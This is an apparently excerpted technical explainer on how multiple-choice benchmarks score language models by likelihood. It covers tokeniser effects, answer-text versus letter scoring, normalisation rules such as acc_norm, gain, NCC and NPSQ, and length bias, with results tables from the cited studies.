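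The tokeniser also affects training. Meister's models all had the same number of layers and were trained on the same documents, but the documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens depending on the tokeniser, and the models' different vocabularies gave them between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters. A difference in BPB between two of these models could come from the extra parameters, the extra training steps or the way the tokeniser divides the text.

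Tomasz Limisiewicz, one of the researchers whom Schaeffer and Koyejo criticise, replied on the social network X in October 2026. He argued that BPB on held-out text similar to the training data is "a good early signal" of performance and allows meaningful comparison across tokenisers, though it isn't a perfect predictor. His reply is about whether BPB predicts performance on tasks, so it doesn't contradict the result for untrained models, which follows directly from the formula.

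Researchers can therefore still use BPB to compare finished models, despite the head start. If a good vocabulary helps a model give real text a higher probability, the model predicts that text better, and BPB should reflect this. The head start becomes a problem when researchers attribute the whole difference in BPB to something else, such as a new network design. Training both networks with the same tokeniser avoids this. If the designs require different tokenisers, researchers could at least report each model's untrained BPB next to its final score to show how far apart the models started.

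## Choosing among candidate continuations by likelihood

To find a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, evaluators score each option as a continuation of the question and take the highest-scoring one. The model's accuracy is the share of questions on which this option is correct.

Accuracy can depend on the tokeniser, as perplexity does, even though the evaluator only compares probabilities from the same model. The options usually differ in length, and evaluators disagree about how to adjust for this. One common rule divides each option's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the tokeniser can affect which option is chosen.

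### Scoring each option

Biderman and colleagues, who develop the open-source LM Evaluation Harness, describe the procedure in detail:

1. Write the question as a prompt that ends with a cue such as "Answer:".
2. Append one of the options to the prompt.
3. Run the model on the combined text and add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, leaving out the prompt's own tokens.
4. If the scoring rule requires it, adjust the sum for the option's length or for how common its wording is.
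5. Do the same for the other options and pick the one with the highest score.

If the rule divides by length, the option with the highest score is also the one with the lowest perplexity per unit of length.

The model doesn't write anything during this test. Each option normally takes its own run of the model, but a single-token option can share a run with other options, because any run that includes the prompt gives a probability for every token that could follow it. Four single-letter options therefore take only one run in total.

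### Answer text or option letters

An evaluator can score either the wording of each option or a letter that stands for it. Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate this with a question from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The question asks which safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system, and the options are safety goggles, breathing mask, rubber gloves and lead apron.

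In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the text of each answer, such as " safety goggles" or " breathing mask", as a continuation. In option-letter scoring, the prompt also lists the four options, labelled A to D, and the evaluator scores only the letters. Researchers often call answer-text scoring "cloze" scoring, after tests in which people fill in a blank. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes it as the traditional method for language models.

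With answer-text scoring, the order of the options cannot matter, because each option is scored without the others in the prompt. For the same reason, the method cannot deal properly with an option such as "none of the above". Option-letter scoring is closer to a multiple-choice exam for people, and the scored answers all have the same length. However, the model must connect each letter to the text beside it, which weaker models often can't do.

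Biderman and colleagues tested several older models both ways on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The margins of error are 2 to 3 percentage points.

| Model | Answer text | Option letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
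| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

When scored on answer letters instead of answer text, GPT-NeoX and Falcon do little better than guessing, while Mistral and Mixtral gain more than 20 points. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% with answer text and 26.5% with letters, so it could identify many of the correct answers but couldn't use the letter format. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers might have concluded that the training data was worthless if letters had been the standard method when they first tested such models.

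*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, reports that OLMo-7B-0424 learned to answer by letter during training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, its letter answers were no better than chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its answer-text score was already informative by then. Later in training the answer-text score levelled off, and letters became the better measure.

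Scoring models on answer text can greatly understate a strong model's ability. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored on answer letters but 69.0% when scored on answer text, where it made almost five times as many errors. Gu and colleagues therefore run both tests on every model and report the higher score.

Some evaluators use a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options but the evaluator scores their full text. The model can then compare the options without having to produce a letter. When Biderman and colleagues tried this on MMLU, Mixtral scored lower with the hybrid (59.7%) than with letters (67.1%), while Falcon scored higher with the hybrid (29.1%) than with letters (25.4%).

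### Four scoring rules

A longer option usually has a lower log-likelihood because the model has more tokens to predict. EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, describes four ways to score options:

- **Raw sum:** the option's log-likelihood, with no adjustment.
- **Per token:** the log-likelihood divided by the option's number of tokens.
- **Per byte:** the log-likelihood divided by the option's number of bytes.
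- **Gain:** the log-likelihood after the question minus the log-likelihood without the question.

The gain measures how much the question raises the option's probability. To find the probability without the question, evaluators run the model again with an empty prompt or a neutral one such as "Answer:". Many papers call this rule PMI, for pointwise mutual information.

Suppose a model scores two options for the question about mould spores, shortened here to " goggles" and " breathing mask". They are 8 and 15 bytes long, including their leading spaces. The model gives them log-likelihoods of −8 and −12 bits, which are probabilities of 1/256 and 1/4096. Without the question, their log-likelihoods are −11 and −17 bits. " breathing mask" is two tokens, and " goggles" may be one or two, depending on the tokeniser.

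| Rule | " goggles" | " breathing mask" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −8 | −12 | goggles |
| Per byte | −8 / 8 = −1.0 | −12 / 15 = −0.8 | mask |
| Per token, if goggles is one token | −8 / 1 = −8 | −12 / 2 = −6 | mask |
| Per token, if goggles is two tokens | −8 / 2 = −4 | −12 / 2 = −6 | goggles |
| Gain | −8 − (−11) = 3 | −12 − (−17) = 5 | mask |

Ranking by the raw sum of log-probabilities selects " goggles", the more probable string. Dividing the sum by the number of bytes selects " breathing mask" instead, because its per-byte perplexity is 1.74, compared with 2 for " goggles". Ranking by gain also selects " breathing mask", because the question makes it 32 times as probable and " goggles" only 8 times.

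The per-token rule gives the right answer with one tokeniser and the wrong answer with the other, although each string has the same probability under both. Two models could therefore make identical predictions about text and still get different accuracies. The other three rules don't count tokens, so they avoid this problem.

In some tests, the choice of rule makes no difference. WinoGrande consists of sentences with a blank and two ways to fill it, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big". The evaluator fills the blank with each option in turn and scores the ending, " is too big", both times. Because the scored text is identical, any adjustment affects both options equally.

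In 2020, OpenAI scored GPT-3 by likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. For ARC, OpenBookQA (another set of science questions) and RACE (a reading test), it instead used the gain, which is how much the question raises an answer's likelihood. According to EleutherAI, the only reason OpenAI gave for treating these three differently was that it improved the results. Choosing a rule this way can raise a published score without any change to the model, so scores from different rules can't be compared fairly.

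### What acc and acc_norm mean

Many papers report two accuracies from the LM Evaluation Harness, called acc and acc_norm. For acc, the program picks the option with the highest raw sum, and for acc_norm it first divides each sum by the option's length.

Sources disagree about whether acc_norm divides by bytes or characters. EleutherAI's description and the 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues say bytes, while Gu and colleagues and Schaeffer and Koyejo say characters. The current code, published in LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics*, divides by characters. It has separate measures for bytes (acc_bytes) and for the gain (acc_mutual_info).

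Normalising by bytes instead of characters can change the selected answer when an option contains a symbol that takes more than one byte. For example, " 3" has two characters and two bytes, while " π" has two characters and three bytes. If a model assigns log-likelihoods of −5 bits to " 3" and −6 bits to " π", the scores per character are −2.5 and −3, so acc_norm selects 3. The scores per byte are −2.5 and −2, so acc_bytes selects π.

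Evaluators also have to decide whether the space before an option counts towards its length. Gu and colleagues specify that it does. The decision can change which option is selected when the options are short. Suppose a model assigns "no" a log-probability of −6 bits and "yes" −8.5 bits. Without the space, "yes" is selected because it scores −2.8 bits per character against −3.0 for "no", but counting the space changes the scores to −2.1 and −2.0, so "no" is selected.

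The harness doesn't offer per-token scores because, EleutherAI explains, they would violate its principle that results should not depend on the tokeniser. Lighteval, a testing program from Hugging Face, does offer them. Its developers' note *Probability Metric + New Normalization* reports that per-token scores worked better than acc_norm for most languages other than English. They may be worth using for that gain when all the models share a tokeniser, but they are risky otherwise.

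### One benchmark, many scores

To show how much these choices matter, Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for the same models. The table gives some of these scores, with the method used for each. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open models. The next three columns come from documents by the developers of Llama 2, OLMo and Llama 3.

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | OLMo paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
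|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | 47.5 | – | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | – | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Solved examples in prompt | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Scored text | answer text | answer text | answer text | letters | better of the two |
| Rule | per character | per character | gain | raw sum | gain for answer text, raw sum for letters |

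Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are less than one point apart on the leaderboard, but 11 points apart in the Llama 3 model card. Both sources put 25 solved examples in the prompt, so the format probably explains most of the difference. The Llama 2 and OLMo papers both use answer text with no examples, but Falcon-7B scores five points higher in the OLMo paper. The different rule may be part of the reason, but other prompt details could also matter.

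OLMES specifies one rule per task for scoring answer text. Gu and colleagues chose these rules after testing the raw sum, per-token, per-character and gain rules on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The last column shows the number of models for which the recommended rule gave the highest accuracy.

| Task | Type of question | Recommended rule | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | gain | 10 of 15 |
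| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | gain | 8 of 15 |
| OpenBookQA | school science | gain | 15 of 15 |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science | per character | 13 of 15 |
| HellaSwag | how a description continues | per character | 15 of 15 |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | per character | 7 of 15 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | per character | 7 of 15 |
| Social IQa | social situations | per character | 13 of 15 |
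| BoolQ | yes or no | raw sum | 7 of 15 |
| WinoGrande | filling a blank | raw sum | all rules agree |

The three tasks that use the gain rule tend to have answers with unusual words. For example, a model may give "Whirlpool bath" a low probability simply because people write "Bathtub" more often. On MMLU, the gain rule was best for slightly more models than the per-character rule was, but it requires extra runs, and Gu and colleagues did not think the difference justified them.

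For BoolQ, they see no need to adjust for length because "yes" and "no" are each a single token. Dividing by the number of characters slightly improved some models' scores, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

With the recommended rules, accuracy was on average at most 1.1 points lower than with the best rule for each model. Choosing between answer text and letters makes a far larger difference for strong models. But the rule that gives the highest accuracy may not be the one that best measures what a model knows. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, criticise OLMES for relying on convention and accuracy alone.

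### Current evaluation suites

Evaluation suites still differ in what they score. FIN-bench-v2, a Finnish suite from 2025, offers ten of its twelve multiple-choice tasks in both answer-text and option-letter form, with five prompts for each. NorEval, a Norwegian suite from the same year, came with raw and per-character accuracy, and Qian and colleagues added the gain and a choice of formats. The French tasks they used have only one format and no gain rule. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of three-option advanced mathematics questions, uses the LM Evaluation Harness with length-normalised scores so that short answers such as "(0,0)" have no advantage.

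Qian and colleagues looked for the methods that are most useful during training. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on different collections of text in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and saved copies of each model as training progressed. They argued that a good method should give scores that rise with training, clearly exceed chance, and rank the models in much the same order across saved copies. They then compared pairs of methods that differed in only one respect and counted how often each choice did better.

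For these small models, answer text won 76% of its comparisons and letters won 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Dividing by characters was slightly better than the alternatives for the small models. Of the rules, the gain separated the small models' scores from chance most clearly, but was the least likely to show steady improvement during training. It no longer separated scores from chance better than the other rules for the larger models. The comparison of formats covers only Norwegian and Finnish, and Qian and colleagues consider the results for the larger models suggestive because they tested only three.

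The choice of scoring method can seriously mislead a developer who uses small models to choose training data. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each trained on a different text collection, with two methods. One used answer text, raw sums and accuracy. The other used answer letters, per-character scores and the probability of the correct answer, and combined the tasks differently. The two methods ranked the collections in largely opposite orders, and the collection that came first with one method came last with the other.

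Similar conflicts arise when researchers measure the effect of a change to a single model. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. They tested SmolLM2-1.7B before and after reducing its parameters to 4 bits each, using 2,000 questions that each pair a correct answer with a false one.

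| Scoring method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer text, average per token | +9.8 points |
| Answer text, raw sum | +0.8 points |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 points |
| Letters, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

Quantisation can appear to improve a model, leave it about the same or damage it, depending on the scoring method. Across eight small models and several sets of questions, the changes measured by scoring the answer text had a correlation of only 0.10 with those measured by scoring the answer letters. Given the random variation in the measurements, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.77.

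Part of the problem is that small models often choose letters by position. The correct answer to each of these questions comes first in the original order. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model tested, scored 97.5% with letters in that order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed the options. Its score with answer text was 47.6%, close to chance. But position doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the disagreement remained when they averaged over all rotations of the options.

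The way a program groups questions for processing can change some answers. When Abbas and colleagues rearranged the groups, at most 0.6% of choices changed in the ordinary models, but between 0.8% and 6.4% changed with a common 8-bit quantisation method. Gu and colleagues note that small numerical differences can flip an answer when two options have nearly equal scores.

### Which models can be scored this way

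Answer-text scoring needs the probability of every token in every option, including unlikely ones, and outsiders can rarely get these from closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, from March 2026, therefore uses log-likelihoods for open-weight models but has closed models write out their answers. Comparing the two groups then mixes differences between models with differences between evaluation methods.

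A few interfaces provide enough information to score option letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens, which consistently included the option letters. The top 20 tokens are rarely enough to score answer text, because a word such as " breathing" could easily fall outside them. *MORABLES* could not get log-probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested.

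Reasoning models pose a further problem, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer letter straight after the question may be a poor predictor of the answer they would reach at the end. Evaluators usually let these models finish writing, then mark the final answer. Since July 2025, the LM Evaluation Harness has had an option to remove the reasoning from the output before marking.

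### Letter scores and written answers

The letter with the highest score is not always the answer that a chat model would write. Suppose that after a question the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", 0.02 to "A" and 0.01 to "B". Option-letter scoring picks A. But a written reply will probably start with "The", and may well be "The correct answer is B". The letter scores then depend on a small share of the probability that has little to do with the reply.

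*My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods on models trained to follow instructions and found that letter scores heavily misrepresented the written answers. The paper warns particularly about sensitive questions, where a model may refuse to answer but option-letter scoring still produces a letter. The letter scores also changed more with the wording of the prompt than the written answers did, and were more biased towards particular options.

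*Look at the Text* (2024) compared models' written answers on MMLU with the answers chosen by probability, and the written answers were generally more accurate. According to the paper, scoring probabilities made sense for earlier models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that evaluators often couldn't interpret what they wrote.

The two methods agree if a model's reply begins with an option letter and the model always writes its most probable token. *MORABLES* points out that they can differ if the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities. An evaluator can therefore check how often a model's replies start with an option letter before relying on letter scores.

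These studies tested the first token of the reply, so they don't show how well answer-text scoring matches written answers. *My Answer is C* questions the reliability of answer-text scoring too and calls for direct comparisons.

Marking written answers is also difficult. Biderman and colleagues note that a program has to find the answer in the reply, and that a model may lose points for a correct answer in an unexpected format. The score also depends on the text generation settings. Biderman and colleagues still consider likelihood useful for weaker models and models without instruction training, which may give the right answer the highest likelihood but be unable to write a usable reply.

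## Length bias and competing wordings

Two problems remain in choosing among answers even when the unit doesn't depend on the tokeniser. A scoring rule can favour short or long options regardless of which is correct. A model may also give most of its probability to wordings of the right answer that are not among the options.

### Short options and long options

*Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, 2022) measured length bias in GPT-2 XL by separating questions whose correct option had the fewest tokens from those whose correct option had the most. The table shows how often two scoring rules picked the correct option. Guessing would get about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 33% on Social IQa.

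| Test | Correct option | Raw sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | shortest | 51.6% | 17.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | longest | 25.2% | 55.3% |
| Social IQa | shortest | 68.7% | 10.7% |
| Social IQa | longest | 15.2% | 78.3% |

The raw sum of log-probabilities favours short options, but dividing it by length over-corrects so much that the model does worse than guessing when the right answer is short. Overall accuracy can hide these biases. On Social IQa, it was 40.5% with the raw sum and 41.4% with the sum divided by length.

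Averages favour long options because the later parts of a phrase are often easy to predict. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort Yahoo questions by topic. The model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" too often with raw probabilities, and "Business & Finance" too often with averages, since "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

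Suppose that after a question about health, the model gives " Health" a probability of 0.1. It gives " Business" 0.04, then " &" 0.9 and " Finance" 0.95.

| | " Health" | " Business & Finance" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.034 |
| Log-likelihood | −3.3 bits | −4.9 bits |
| Average per token | −3.3 bits | −1.6 bits |
| Average per byte | −0.47 bits | −0.26 bits |

" Health" has the highest raw sum, but " Business & Finance" has the highest average per token and per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens therefore doesn't remove the length bias.

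A simple formula shows when each rule is fair. Suppose that the first token of an option costs *a* bits and each later token costs *b* bits, so an option of *n* tokens has a loss of

a + b × (n − 1)

If *b* is zero, length doesn't affect the total, and the raw sum is fair. If *b* equals *a*, the total is proportional to length, and the average is fair. When *b* is between zero and *a*, the raw sum favours short options and the average favours long ones. For example, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, a two-token option has a total loss of 6 bits and an average of 3, while a five-token option has a total of 9 and an average of 1.8. The two rules always agree when the options are equally long, and are more likely to disagree when the lengths vary more.

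Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, likewise found that dividing by length often over-corrects. The paper analyses when each rule is appropriate and how its bias depends on the distribution of option lengths. It proposes an alternative, Bayesian accuracy, which computes each option's probability under an explicit prior over answer length, meaning an assumption about how likely each length is before seeing the options' scores.

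Bayesian accuracy removes length effects that grow in proportion to length, and it needs no extra runs of the model. Across the benchmarks and numbers of solved examples that Oostermeijer tested, it had less length bias than the raw sum or the length-normalised score.

For very short answers, part of the problem is that one option can be the beginning of another. Suppose a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, and a model gives "2" a probability of 0.5 as the first digit of the answer to an addition problem. After "2", it gives "0" a probability of 0.8 and the end of the answer 0.1. Summing the log-probabilities of the digits alone gives 2 a probability of 0.5 and 20 only 0.4, although the model is far more likely to write 20 than to stop after "2".

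*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a program that avoids this by scoring a line break after each answer. In the example, 2 then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while 20 has 0.4 if the model is certain to stop there. An earlier version used averages per token, but according to the manual, such an average "is not the probability of any event". Including the line break makes the score the probability of a complete answer, but it doesn't help when the model would have expressed the same answer in other words.

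### Several wordings for one answer

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, illustrate it with a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. The options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers:

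| Answer | After the question | Without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub (not an option) | 0.40 | | |
| bath (not an option) | 0.30 | | |
| puddle | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 |
| whirlpool bath | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |

The model assigns a total probability of 0.72 to some kind of bath, yet the raw sum selects "puddle". An evaluator could in principle add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, but nobody can list them all.

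Holtzman and colleagues instead divided each option's probability by its prior, the probability the model gives it without the question. They estimated the prior using a short phrase suited to the type of task. The gain is the logarithm of this ratio, so both produce the same ranking. "Whirlpool bath" is an uncommon phrase, but the question makes it 200 times as probable, so it ranks first.

By Bayes' rule, the correction selects the option that makes the question most probable:

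p(option | question) / p(option) = p(question | option) / p(question)

The denominator on the right is the same for every option. A question about bathing should be roughly as probable given "bath" as given "whirlpool bath", so the test's choice of wording matters less. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that different questions now compete for each answer. "Water" answers so many questions that it makes no single one very probable, so its score is too low.

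They also worked out when competing wordings could change the model's choice. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. In general, competing wordings cannot change the choice if

1 − total probability of the options < probability of the top option − probability of the runner-up

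This test requires no list of synonyms, only the probabilities that the evaluator already has.

### Where the prior correction helps

Wiegreffe and colleagues reported that the correction proposed by Holtzman and colleagues beat the raw sum in most of their tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, both without solved examples and with four. OpenAI had found earlier that a similar correction improved GPT-3's results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

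Kumar tested the same formula on GPT-2 XL, and also a version that applies only part of the correction. The task in COPA is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

| Test | Raw sum | Average per token | Full prior correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 74.2% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 37.2% | 33.8% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.8% | 29.4% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
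| ARC-Easy | 58.3% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| PIQA | 70.7% | 71.3% | 60.0% | 70.8% |

The full correction gains more than 10 points on CommonsenseQA but loses more than 10 on PIQA. Each PIQA question has two options, and for 65% of the questions GPT-2 XL gives the correct option the higher probability even when the question is left out. The raw sum got 94% of these questions right and 27% of the others, while the full correction got 54% and 71%.

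The prior can contain real evidence, although Kumar regards reliance on it as a bias that PIQA happens to reward. If a wrong option describes something physically absurd, a model may reasonably give it a low probability whatever the question is. The correction discards that evidence along with any irrelevant preference for common words.

The partial correction subtracts only a fraction *g* of the prior's logarithm:

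score = log p(option | question) − g × log p(option | neutral prompt)

g = sum over all tokens t of √(p(t | question) × p(t | neutral prompt))

The probabilities in the second formula are for the first token after each prompt. If the question doesn't change the model's predictions, *g* is 1 and every option scores zero. If the two sets of predictions barely overlap, *g* is close to 0 and the score is nearly the raw sum. This assumes that a model relies less on its prior when the question has changed its predictions a lot. On CommonsenseQA, the rule's accuracy also varied less with option length, at 38.5% when the correct option was the shortest and 49.6% when it was the longest.

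Competing wordings matter less when the prompt lists the options, because the options show the model which words to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For models trained to follow instructions, when the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competing wordings could have changed no more than 5% of the choices on any of the three tests.

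The prior correction still raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the models that did better with the options listed. Two models without instruction training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie, did substantially worse with the options listed, even though they gave the options more probability. Competing wordings are therefore not the only cause of low scores, and a gain from the prior correction does not prove that they were the cause. Kumar derived the same formula without assuming that wordings compete, by requiring all options to score equally when there is no question.

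### Normalised contextual calibration

In text classification, the options are fixed labels, some of them long. Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries, has 77 labels, including "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". Many earlier methods considered only a label's first token, so they could not distinguish these two labels, which both start with "card".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine length normalisation with the prior correction in a method called normalised contextual calibration (NCC). For a label of *n* tokens,

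NCC score = p(label | text)^(1/n) / average of p(label | empty input)^(1/n)

The denominator is an average over five inputs without content: an empty string, a space, "N/A", a mask symbol and "Lorem ipsum". In the example about health, the numerators are 0.1 for " Health" and 0.32 for " Business & Finance". If the denominators are 0.02 and 0.30, the scores are 5 and 1.1, so the prediction is " Health". Dividing offsets the high average probability of " Business & Finance", because the phrase is almost as predictable when there is no text to classify.

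The root matters because gains multiply across tokens. If the text doubles the probability of each token in a four-token label, the whole label becomes 16 times as probable. Without the root, that label would rank above a one-token label that became 5 times as probable. NCC takes the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and so ranks the one-token label first. With a single empty input, NCC is equivalent to ranking the labels by gain per token.

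The table shows macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B with five solved examples in the classification prompts. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives every label equal weight.

| Task | Raw sum | Average per token | Prior correction alone | NCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 labels | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Banking77, 77 labels | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| Average of 8 classification tasks | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
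| OpenBookQA | 24.8 | 32.8 | 33.2 | 37.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.7 | 57.3 | 34.7 | 58.4 |

On the classification tasks, NCC's average score was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than the next best method's for all five models tested. It did worse than the raw sum on AG News, where the examples in the prompt already show the model every label. The gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller and less consistent. With Mistral 7B, for example, NCC scored 32.1 on OpenBookQA, while the average per token scored 33.7.

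The prior correction alone performs badly in this study because it penalises short labels too heavily. It lowers the CommonsenseQA score by 21 points, whereas in Kumar's tests it raised accuracy by almost 11 points. The studies used different models and neutral prompts, and the estimate of the prior depends on both. An evaluator who uses the correction should therefore report the neutral prompt and check that the results hold with another.

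NCC also brings back a dependence on the tokeniser, because *n* is a number of tokens. The Banking77 labels average 3.51 tokens with Llama 3.1's tokeniser and 3.75 with that of GPT-J, an older open model.

### How much the question changes the choice

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured how often a model's choice depends more on the options than on the question. They took the two highest-scoring options and compared the top option's lead over the second with and without the question. They called the choice "choice sensitive" if the lead without the question was larger than the amount the question added to it.

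In the example about mould spores, " goggles" led " breathing mask" by 4 bits after the question (−8 against −12) and by 6 bits without it (−11 against −17). The question therefore reduced the lead by 2 bits, and " goggles" has the higher raw sum only because it was already more probable without the question.

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. About 50 to 60% of choices were choice sensitive with answer-text scoring, compared with 20 to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Dividing by length did not reduce the share, and in some cases increased it. Larger models generally had lower shares, most clearly with answer-text scoring.

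Their alternative score is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ):

NPSQ = [log p(option | question) − log p(option)] / [−log p(option)]

If the prompt lists the options, both probabilities are also conditional on that list. The numerator is the gain, and the denominator is the option's surprisal without the question, so NPSQ is the share of that surprisal that the question removes. It is 3/11 = 0.27 for " goggles" and 5/17 = 0.29 for " breathing mask", which therefore scores higher.

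NPSQ divides the gain by the option's surprisal without the question. This limits the advantage of long options, whose higher surprisal can fall further. Suppose the question lowers one option's surprisal from 20 bits to 14 and another's from 6 to 2. The gain rule selects the first option, with a gain of 6 bits against 4, but NPSQ selects the second, with a score of 0.67 against 0.30. Neither the gain nor NPSQ uses the token count.

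To test the scores, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with an irrelevant one that no person would choose. The table gives the share of questions on which the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the irrelevant option.

| Irrelevant option | Test and format | Usual score | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, everyone." | HellaSwag, answer text | 93.2% (raw sum) | below 0.2% |
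| A longer greeting | ARC-Challenge, answer text | 41.3% (length-normalised) | below 0.2% |
| An instruction to choose a given letter | MMLU, letters | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| A claim to be the best answer | MMLU, options listed and full text scored | 24.7% (raw sum) | 5.7% |

Adding the short greeting as an option lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 54 points when options were scored by the raw sum. Options like this are unusually probable even without a question, and NPSQ corrects for that, so the test suits it well. But real wrong answers are usually on topic, and the question may raise their probability too. NPSQ was also less robust in other models. Mistral 7B's accuracy dropped noticeably when the prompt listed the options and one of them was irrelevant.

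On the original questions, NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the usual scores with answer text, and slightly lower accuracy when the prompt listed the options and the model chose a letter. When Llama's choices on MMLU depended mainly on the options, about 69% were wrong with answer text, but about 60% were right with letters, so removing the preference for particular options loses some correct answers in the letter format. Cho and colleagues argue that a model did not reach those answers by understanding the question. That is a reason to use NPSQ to measure comprehension, but not to predict how often a model will be right.

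### When models favour long options

When a model reads all the options before it answers, length bias can run in the opposite direction. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied models that answer questions about photographs by choosing among four descriptions of what the photograph might show. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the descriptions so that the correct one was about half or about twice as long as the others.

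The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the descriptions did not name the species or breed.

| Photographs | Correct option | No correction | Prior correction | Length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | short | 26.6% | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | long | 93.4% | 74.5% | 85.8% |
| Dogs | short | 33.2% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Dogs | long | 90.8% | 73.5% | 82.3% |

The prior correction and length normalisation both help when the right answer is short and hurt when it is long. Averaged over the two cases, and including tests in which the descriptions gave names, the prior correction changed accuracy by at most 2 points, and length normalisation raised it by about 1 to 5 points.

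The gap between short and long answers may be partly due to detail, because the long correct descriptions mention more visible features than the short ones. The effect of length normalisation is also puzzling, because the published formula divides the log-likelihood by the option's length. Log-likelihoods are negative, so this should favour long options even more. The actual calculation may have been different.

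The researchers also tried taking the answer from earlier layers of the network, where the preference for long options was weaker. On the bird photographs, doing this for every question raised accuracy from 26.6% to 45.5% when the right answer was short, but cut it from 93.4% to 24.7% when the right answer was long. Accuracy improved in both cases only when the program was given the right answer's length category (short or long) in advance, which an evaluator does not know in a real test.

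### Assumptions and extra runs

The methods differ in their assumptions and in how many times the evaluator has to run the model. The last column gives the extra runs for answer-text scoring, which normally takes one run per option.

| Method | Assumption | Extra runs per option |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | The most probable wording is the model's answer | 0 |
| Division by length | Every unit of length should cost about the same | 0 |
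| Bayesian accuracy | The chosen prior over answer lengths is suitable | 0 |
| Full prior correction | A probability without the question says nothing about correctness | 1 |
| Partial prior correction | The prior matters less when the question changes the predictions more | 1 |
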